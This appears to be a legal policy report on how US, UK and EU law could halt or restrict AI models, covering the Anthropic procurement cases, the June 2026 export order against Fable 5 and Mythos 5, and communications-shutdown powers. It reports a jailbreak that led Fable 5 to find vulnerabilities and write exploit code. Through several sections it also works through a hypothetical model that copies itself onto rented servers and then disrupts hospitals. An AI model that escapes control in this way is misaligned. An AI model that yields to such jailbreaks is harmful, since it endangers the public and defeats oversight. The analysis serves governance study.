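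Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had also used a second purchasing law. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier openly enforcing limits in its contract is not one. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She contrasted the claimed danger with officials' talk at the time of using the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential, and with their continued contract negotiations. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as finding no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

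The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was far more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas held that this requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks.

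He also accepted a forecast as sufficient, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent it from performing military functions (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

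The majority was also lenient about procedure. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the judges excused missing procedural steps because following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic filed the request on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the case was still open that month.

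A government defending a halt order would cite the D.C. Circuit, which was willing to accept a reasonable fear as enough. But in that case the government was a wartime customer choosing what its own military would use. Judges may well demand more when it closes a service that millions of other people use. Lin's ruling also shows that officials can damage their own case, for example by calling a model dangerous while negotiating to buy more of it.

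### Acting without a statute

If all these statutes proved too narrow, a President might claim that the Constitution itself lets him stop a dangerous model. The leading case on that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

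Truman's lawyers knew that the Defense Production Act then allowed the government to seize property, but they considered its procedure too slow for the crisis. The Supreme Court did not accept this as a reason to bypass the Act. A President who skipped a statute's conditions during an AI incident because they took too long to meet would face the same difficulty.

Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* has become the usual guide for later cases. He reasoned that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when he goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, his power is uncertain and may depend on events. Congress has not given the President a general power to halt AI models, though it has given him other emergency powers, including those over communications in section 706 of the Communications Act. The AI Kill Switch Act is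 still pending, which does not count as a refusal by Congress. But if Congress voted it down, a President who then ordered a shutdown on his own authority would be in a position much like Truman's, because Congress had rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

### The replication case under both Acts

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. The President could declare an emergency despite the doubt, but IEEPA also requires a foreign source for the threat and a foreign interest in the property. If a foreign company owns the servers, he could block dealings with them "during the pendency of an investigation", before officials know whether a copy exists. Officials would still need some evidence, because in 2009 a federal court in Ohio held that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing a charity's assets during an investigation without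 probable cause. If an American rented the servers from an American company, the President would probably have nothing to block.

The Defense Production Act might be more useful for getting the developer's logs. Officials can use its information power without proving an emergency, so unlike the British minister, they might not need the logs before they could demand them. They would have to tie the demand to the Act's purposes, for example by asking what is needed to protect critical infrastructure. The developer could object that their real purpose was to investigate an accident, and a court fight over a subpoena might outlast the incident.

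By stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy. If it is running in Germany on a German company's servers, the threat has at least a partly foreign source and the servers are foreign property. The President could forbid American companies to provide network connections, software or payment services to the host, but he could not order the German company to switch off its machines. If the copy is in Texas, whether IEEPA applies depends on who owns the servers and who rented them. A foreign thief's control of the account would supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires, but the AI system's own control would not, because an AI system is not a foreign national. IEEPA is therefore better suited to stolen weights than to a loss of control.

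In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. The danger is now plain, but IEEPA's foreign requirements still apply, so it gives the President little power over a copy that runs only on American servers. Under the Defense Production Act, he could put hospitals' orders for replacement equipment and security services ahead of other customers'. He might also direct American hosting companies to stop running the copy and give the computing capacity to hospitals. That order would be easier to defend if the hospitals needed the capacity than if officials only wanted to turn the copy off.

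## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export-control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Under that law, companies need a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The order covered only foreigners, but within hours nobody could use either model. The Commerce Department lifted the order 18 days later.

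### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards before the launch.

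Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 too. Its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

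Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead counts the 90 minutes from the written order, which would mean Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours. If the deadline was given by phone, it ran out at 2:30 p.m., before the written order arrived. The deadline would then have been a demand backed by a threat, and only the later letter would have had clear legal force.

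### How an order about foreigners became a general halt

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a report carried by News Times. Anthropic needed a licence, "until further notice", to export either model to any country or to provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

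In export-control law, people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents count as foreign persons, even if they live in the US. Americans could still lawfully use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that they might include researchers needed to fix the fault.

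Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and knew the order would do so. Anthropic says that in the earlier phone call the government demanded the complete removal of both models, which supports this argument. Export law gave officials no direct power to order that removal for American users.

### What the law requires

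The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by adding types of items to a public control list. A Biden-era rule put the weights of advanced AI models on that list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The department used an "is informed" letter for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect at once, without public rule-making. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

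Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, a regulation on military intelligence, allows a licence requirement where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used by or diverted to a foreign military-intelligence service. It applies to a defined set of countries that includes China and Russia. The second, a section of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

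Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer, and Lutnick did not identify a military-intelligence use. As for the second, four members of Congress from both parties asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

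Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he was contrasting these letters with ordinary licence applications, so his testimony does not settle whether the section on emerging technology requires its own process.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

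Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a factory in Ohio that shows controlled blueprints to a German engineer has legally exported them to Germany.

The rule plausibly covers Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. It is much harder to apply to customers, who use the model without receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this use as a release. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought this necessary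 because the controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software.

The department could reply that access can give away the technology indirectly. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

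Another argument is that some of the model's answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. This argument would justify blocking answers that contain such information, but a ban on all foreign access would also need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate those answers from harmless ones.

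Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's case was. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible", but he wrote that before Bloomberg reported which provisions Lutnick had cited. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have previously treated published computer code as protected speech. Bullock's view is more persuasive because the cited provisions are a poor fit.

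### The evidence and the missing standard of proof

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for such assessments. The department has not published an evaluation supporting the order.

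Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but the government has not published anything that contradicts them.

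Anthropic also says the Center's researchers tested the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the body Kessler named as assessor thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. Anthropic does not say when the researchers reached that view.

Anthropic and US officials were partly assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced and found that anyone could get the same results from other models. Officials were more concerned with what the model could do if its safeguards failed. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, so a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's.

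That is a forecast, and it needs a threshold. Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone will eventually find a much broader jailbreak. If any jailbreak is enough, the government could halt every model as capable as Fable 5. Amazon's report may not have been enough if the jailbreak must make a serious attack appreciably more likely.

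The phrase "unacceptable risk" does not specify how likely the misuse must be or how strong the evidence must be, and the regulation has no imminence requirement. The members of Congress asked Lutnick which "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied, but the department has not published any.

### Criticism and defence of the order

Critics objected that the order came without warning or a stated trigger. CEPA, a policy institute, criticized the government for reviewing the model before launch and then disabling it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Transformer accepted that dangerous models may need government oversight but called this intervention arbitrary because it had no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it. Other developers could not tell from the order how to avoid a similar one.

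The risk of favouritism is harder to assess. Anthropic was already suing over its exclusion from the military's supply chain, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". A company's attitude may affect whether it will fix a fault, but it is not evidence of military-intelligence use. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That was a request rather than an order, but it suggests that officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

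Some of the officials' concern predated Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos but before Fable 5's release. The organizations added included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. This history makes a real security motive more believable, but it also suggests that the bypass prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

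Sacks defended the order as a last resort, saying that officials acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). If the danger was as grave as officials believed, waiting for a hearing could have given attackers time to use the bypass. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

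The shutdown also harmed security, because defenders could no longer use the models. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited appropriate safeguards and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

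By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt information about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises go well beyond fixing one fault. Because the order had no end date or published conditions for lifting it, Anthropic had little basis for refusing a demand as excessive.

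The June order may also influence companies that never receive one. Ten days earlier, an executive order from President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to the government before release, and had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary scheme.

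Anthropic did not challenge the export controls in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and asked a federal court in Washington to set it aside. The department withdrew the order a week later, and there is no public report of a ruling on whether it was lawful. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a future challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

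### The replication case under export control

In stage one, the Commerce Department could send the developer a letter while experts still disagreed about the logs, because "unacceptable risk" does not require a confirmed event. But the risk must involve foreign military intelligence. Suspicion that a hostile state stole the weights would fit the regulation well, while suspicion that the model copied itself would fit only if such a state might obtain the copy. The developer might have to suspend its public service because of the letter, but this would not affect the suspected copy.

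In stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy. If it is in Germany, the weights have left the United States, and their transfer is much closer to an ordinary export than a customer's question is. But a licence requirement can only forbid a transfer, and this one has already happened without the developer's consent. If the copy is in Texas, the department could tell the hosting company that it needs a licence to send the weights abroad or give a foreigner access to them. The company could comply and still leave the copy running.

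By stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems, and the government needs someone to disconnect it. Export control gives the government no direct power to order a disconnection, even by an American host. The June order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to obey.

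## Wartime and emergency powers over communications in the US and the UK

An official who cannot order a developer to switch off a model might instead cut the network that connects it to everyone else. The power to cut networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 in the US and mainly from section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 in Britain.

### Radio and wire under section 706

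Section 706, codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, gives the President separate powers over radio and wire communication. The President can use the radio power in many kinds of emergency, but the wire power only during war or the threat of war.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The President proclaims war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve US neutrality | The President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States |
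| What he may close or take over | Radio stations and some devices usable for navigation | Any "facility or station for wire communication" |
| When the power ends | No fixed date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |
| Compensation | For government use or control | For government use or control |

Data centres normally connect to the outside world by fibre-optic cable, so the President would need the power over wire communications to cut one off. A disaster with no threat of war would not trigger that power.

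Under either power, the President need only "deem" the step necessary for national security or defence, and the section sets no standard of proof beyond his own judgement. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain him. As worded, the wire power also requires no connection between the war and the facility, so a President who proclaimed a threat of war with one country could close an unrelated facility.

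Closing a facility can include removing its equipment. This power matters more than the fines, because a company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000. An individual who disobeys in order to injure the United States faces up to 20 years in prison.

If the government uses or controls a facility, the President decides how much to pay. An owner who rejects that amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section provides no payment for a facility that the government only closes, so its owner would have to argue that the closure was a taking of property under the Constitution.

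Congress's right to end the wire power early by concurrent resolution is also doubtful, because such a resolution does not go to the President for signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot override executive action without presenting its decision to the President.

### From ships' radios to telephone lines

Under the Radio Act of 1912, station licences let the President close a station in time of war, public peril or disaster. Opderbeck (2013) writes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 Contain a Hidden Internet Kill Switch?* that President Wilson used the Act to put all radio stations under the Navy in the First World War. Congress later carried the power over into the Communications Act of 1934.

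Wilson also took over the telephone and telegraph systems, under a 1918 resolution that lapsed after the war. Congress added a permanent power over wire communications to section 706 in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) explains that the military might need a line at once and would otherwise have to negotiate with the country's several thousand independent telephone companies. The committee also wanted the power to cover the thousands of miles of wire owned by companies in other businesses. An AI company therefore could not escape the power merely by showing that it is not a telephone company.

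### Whether an American data centre is a wire facility

The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable, including facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Internet traffic fits this definition, and according to Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, the wire power covers internet networks. But this interpretation is untested. According to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, said that section 706 "has not been directly applied to the internet".

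A data centre's routers and cables carry traffic in and out, so they are plausibly facilities for wire communication. The processors that run a model produce the answers that the network then carries. A model is therefore more like a person speaking on the telephone than like the telephone line, and only the line is a communications facility.

The government could reply that the whole building is a wire facility because customers can reach it only by wire. On that reading, almost any office with an internet connection would also be a wire facility. Judges who apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress, would probably reject that reading.

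A hosted chatbot closely fits the Act's definition of an "information service", which is the offering of a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or retrieving information via telecommunications. Congress defined information services separately from transmission, which suggests that a chatbot uses a communications network but is not one.

The better view is therefore that the President could close a data centre's outside connections during a proclaimed war or threat of war, but could not order the processors switched off or the weights deleted. His power probably does not extend to the cables between processors either, because the Act covers interstate and foreign communication, not traffic inside a single building.

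The President's power to close radio devices does not extend to ordinary computers. Since 1951 it has covered devices that emit radio waves across a very wide range of frequencies, which includes the weak signals computers give off, but only if the device is suitable as a navigational aid at more than five miles.

### The 2010 argument about an "internet kill switch"

In February 2010, Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the attorney general in a simulated cyberattack on the United States. She said there was no settled law on what the President could order private companies to do. Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper then introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have created new emergency powers.

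Critics said the bill would give the President an internet kill switch. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the bill included authority to "shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). Lieberman replied that the President already had such a switch under section 706, if one was technically feasible. In his statement, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, he called the existing power a "sledgehammer" and the bill a "scalpel".

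The committee approved the bill unanimously in June. In its report, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the committee accepted that the President could shut down a network under section 706. It was unsure whether he could order a milder measure, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power station operator.

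That doubt would affect any attempt to stop an AI system with section 706, because officials would usually want to block one model's traffic and leave the rest running. The government has a partial answer in an early Justice Department opinion, which concluded that the radio power allowed the President to control a station to stop particular messages, without taking it over completely. The wire power also permits "use or control", so by the same reasoning an agency could take control of a carrier's equipment to filter out one model's traffic. The government would then owe the carrier compensation.

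The bill had a much more precise trigger than section 706. Someone had to be exploiting, or about to exploit, a weakness in critical infrastructure whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The committee expected officials to judge the severity of the disruption by factors such as more than 2,500 prompt deaths or more than $25 billion in economic damage in the first year. Emergency measures had to be the least disruptive necessary and would expire after 30 days unless the President extended them. Any extension beyond 120 days would need approval from Congress.

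The bill never became law. West, writing later about massive cyberattacks, argues that existing American powers are "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers and networks. Her argument is more persuasive than Lieberman's when applied to AI, because his depended on closing whole networks and left the status of milder orders uncertain.

### The secret protocol for mobile networks

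In March 2006, US officials also approved Standard Operating Procedure 303, which sets out how commercial and private wireless networks would shut down in a national crisis and then restart. State homeland security advisers or officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would decide whether to cut service. A federal coordinating centre would then ask them a series of questions to check that the shutdown was necessary.

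The public has never seen those questions in full. EPIC, a privacy group, requested them in July 2012. A year earlier, San Francisco's transit agency had cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to stop a protest, which showed how an official could use a shutdown against lawful speech. DHS first replied to EPIC that it could find no relevant records. EPIC sued, and in November 2013 a federal judge ordered the department to release the procedure.

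The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in February 2015. Freedom of information law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. The government had argued that release would endanger people near a bomb. The lower court judge had wanted it to identify those people more specifically, but the appeals court held that the law did not require this. According to the Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the appeals court concluded that DHS could withhold "much, if not all" of the procedure. DHS released a redacted version that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

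Standard Operating Procedure 303 is only a procedure, so the official who uses it still needs a legal power such as section 706. It would do little against a model in a data centre connected by cable. But it includes a plan for restoring service, a step that Perez found AI governance instruments usually neglect. The same secrecy would be a drawback in a protocol for AI, since a company could not tell what evidence officials needed before cutting it off.

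### The British power to suspend a network

Under section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003*, the Secretary of State must have "reasonable grounds for believing" that action is necessary to protect the public from a threat to public safety or health, or in the interests of national security. This is a stricter standard than the President's "deems", because a court can examine the grounds. The section does not require war, a declared emergency or an imminent threat.

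The minister directs Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then suspend or restrict the company's right to provide a network, a service or "associated facilities". Ofcom can suspend everything the company provides or only a named part. A restriction could, for example, forbid an internet provider from carrying traffic to and from particular servers. Ministers therefore have the kind of narrow option that the Senate committee doubted the President had.

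A direction under section 132 can take effect as soon as Ofcom notifies the company. The company gets its chance to object "as soon as practicable" afterwards, when it can comment on the direction's effect and propose ways to remedy the problem. The direction lasts indefinitely unless Ofcom specifies otherwise, and Parliament does not vote on it. By contrast, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse within 30 days.

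Unlike the American system, the section provides no payment from the government to the company. Instead, Ofcom can require the company to compensate its customers for losses and for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". A hosting company could therefore lose its business and owe its customers money because of what somebody else's model did. Section 133, another of the Act's *Powers to deal with emergencies* (2003), makes it an offence to provide a suspended network or service.

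### Whether a British data centre is a network or facility

Section 32 of the Act defines an electronic communications network as a system for conveying signals of any description by electrical, magnetic or electromagnetic energy. The definition includes the equipment, software and stored data that the provider uses to convey those signals. It covers private networks as well as those open to the public, and operating a network counts as providing it. A data centre's outside connections and its internal network both seem to qualify.

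A frontier model usually runs on many processors that must exchange data constantly, so suspending the internal network between them would stop the model even though the processors still had power. A court might resist this use of a telecommunications law, but the law's wording supports it better than the American Act's does.

Ministers could also argue that the whole data centre is an "associated facility". Section 32 covers facilities available for use in association with a network to make possible, or support, other services provided over it, and a data centre makes online AI services possible in this way. The objection is that this reading would also cover every computer that hosts a website, when Parliament was regulating telecommunications. The ministers' argument has merit, but it is uncertain whether it would succeed.

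The Act probably does not cover the model itself. Its weights are stored data, but the provider does not use them to convey signals. A chatbot service is not mainly a way of conveying signals either, and its answers resemble the "content" that the Act excludes from communications services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would deal with data centres more directly, through national security directions.

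Section 132 lets a minister suspend a dangerous data centre's network. That power is close to the "big red button" that Alex Sobel told Parliament did not exist.

### Removing a supplier from telephone networks

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets the Secretary of State designate a company that supplies public networks, then direct communications providers to restrict or stop using that supplier's goods, services or facilities. The Secretary of State must consider the direction necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate. The providers and the supplier must normally be consulted first, unless consultation would harm national security.

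The government used this power against Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. In July 2020 it announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had restricted Huawei's access to chips, and British security officials no longer believed they could manage the risks of its future equipment. Their assessment was a forecast, and the government did not have to prove that Huawei had sabotaged a network. In October 2022, ministers designated the company and gave binding directions to 35 operators.

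A minister could use the same power to order a telephone network's operator to stop using a developer's AI model that helps run the network, but the direction would not bind banks, hospitals or ordinary users. The long timetable for Huawei shows that a supplier can be difficult to remove once networks depend on it. An operator could probably disconnect a hosted model faster than it could replace thousands of masts, provided it had another way to run the network.

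### What cutting a network stops

Disconnecting a data centre prevents users from reaching a model there and prevents the model from sending commands or copying itself elsewhere over that connection. The model can keep running on the isolated machines. Its weights and logs also stay there, so investigators can examine them and officials can reverse the decision.

Disconnecting an AI system does not stop copies that have already moved elsewhere. If a model has planted malicious software in a hospital's computers, that software may keep working without further instructions. A partial cut may also fail, because internet traffic can take another route. The Senate committee attributed this feature to the internet's military origins, when engineers wanted communication to survive an attack on one part of the network.

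Cutting off more of the network is more likely to isolate the model but does more damage. Engineers often need the network to repair affected systems, and hospitals need it to reach records and suppliers. In Britain, a broad block would also have to satisfy European human rights rulings on internet blocking.

### The replication case under both communications laws

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. Section 706 depends on what the President deems necessary, so his main difficulty is meeting its trigger rather than the weak evidence. He might proclaim a threat of war if officials suspect that a hostile state stole the weights, but he has no obvious war to proclaim if they suspect that the model copied itself, since an AI system is not a country.

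The British minister has an easier test to meet. She needs reasonable grounds for believing that action is necessary to protect the public from a threat, and she can have those grounds before anyone proves that a copy exists. Credible reports from engineers might justify restricting a few suspect servers, but they would be much weaker grounds for closing the hosting company's whole network. Section 132 does not let her demand the developer's logs, so she would need another power to get better evidence.

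By stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy, but it has done no damage. If the copy is in Texas, confirmation gives the President no additional powers, because an escaped model is still not a war. He could proclaim a national emergency and close radio stations, but that would not affect the fibre connection. If the copy is in Manchester, the British minister could have Ofcom restrict the hosting company's network or forbid the company's internet provider to carry its traffic. Restricting the internet provider is legally safer, because it clearly provides a communications network. If the copy is abroad, the minister could restrict its traffic only on networks in Britain.

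In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payments. The President could plausibly proclaim a public disaster, but that would still give him only the radio power, and closing mobile networks would make things worse for the hospitals. He might be tempted to treat the disruption as an enemy attack before investigators knew who or what was responsible. In Britain, the threat to public safety is now obvious, and the minister must decide which connections to cut. Cutting off the servers that host the copy could help. Suspending the hospitals' own networks might protect their equipment but also stop staff from reaching patient records.

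## EU AI Act powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly allows officials to take an AI model off the market, unlike the British and American statutes described so far. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. But the Act is a product-safety law. Its powers concern what companies supply to customers in Europe, so they are poorly suited to a model that has escaped or that its developer never released.

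The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task. A system is the finished product, such as the chatbot itself or a hospital's triage software. National authorities police most systems under Articles 79 to 82. The AI Office, part of the Commission, polices models under Articles 90 to 93.

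### What a national authority must find

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can order companies to withdraw them. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires an authority to evaluate an AI system when the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in foreseeable use, so the authority can act before an accident happens.

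The authority can order action only after finding that the system "does not comply" with the Act. It then requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the system back from customers or disables it. If the company does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict or ban the system on its national market.

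Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and authorities in the other countries must act too. If anyone objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notification to settle the dispute, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The first country's ban can stay in force throughout, but extending it to the rest of the EU can take months.

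Companies might try to avoid these rules by classifying a system as not high-risk. Article 80 lets an authority check that classification when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system is high-risk. The high-risk category is based mainly on how a system is used, for example in hiring or electricity supply.

### A system that complies but is still dangerous

Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The risk doesn't have to be serious or imminent. After evaluating the system and consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the national market surveillance authority must require the company to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets. The Commission later decides whether the measure was justified.

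This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger based on risk alone, but it will have little use for some time. The national procedure began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. However, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

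Until then, authorities can mainly enforce the prohibitions and the transparency rules. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and dangerous systems that breach the transparency rules. A general chatbot that helped criminals break into banks might therefore present a risk without breaking any rule that a national authority could enforce.

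### The AI Office's power over developers' own products

The same amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), transferred authority over the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. When one company or group builds both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now the sole authority over the system. Exceptions include safety components of critical infrastructure and systems used in the courts.

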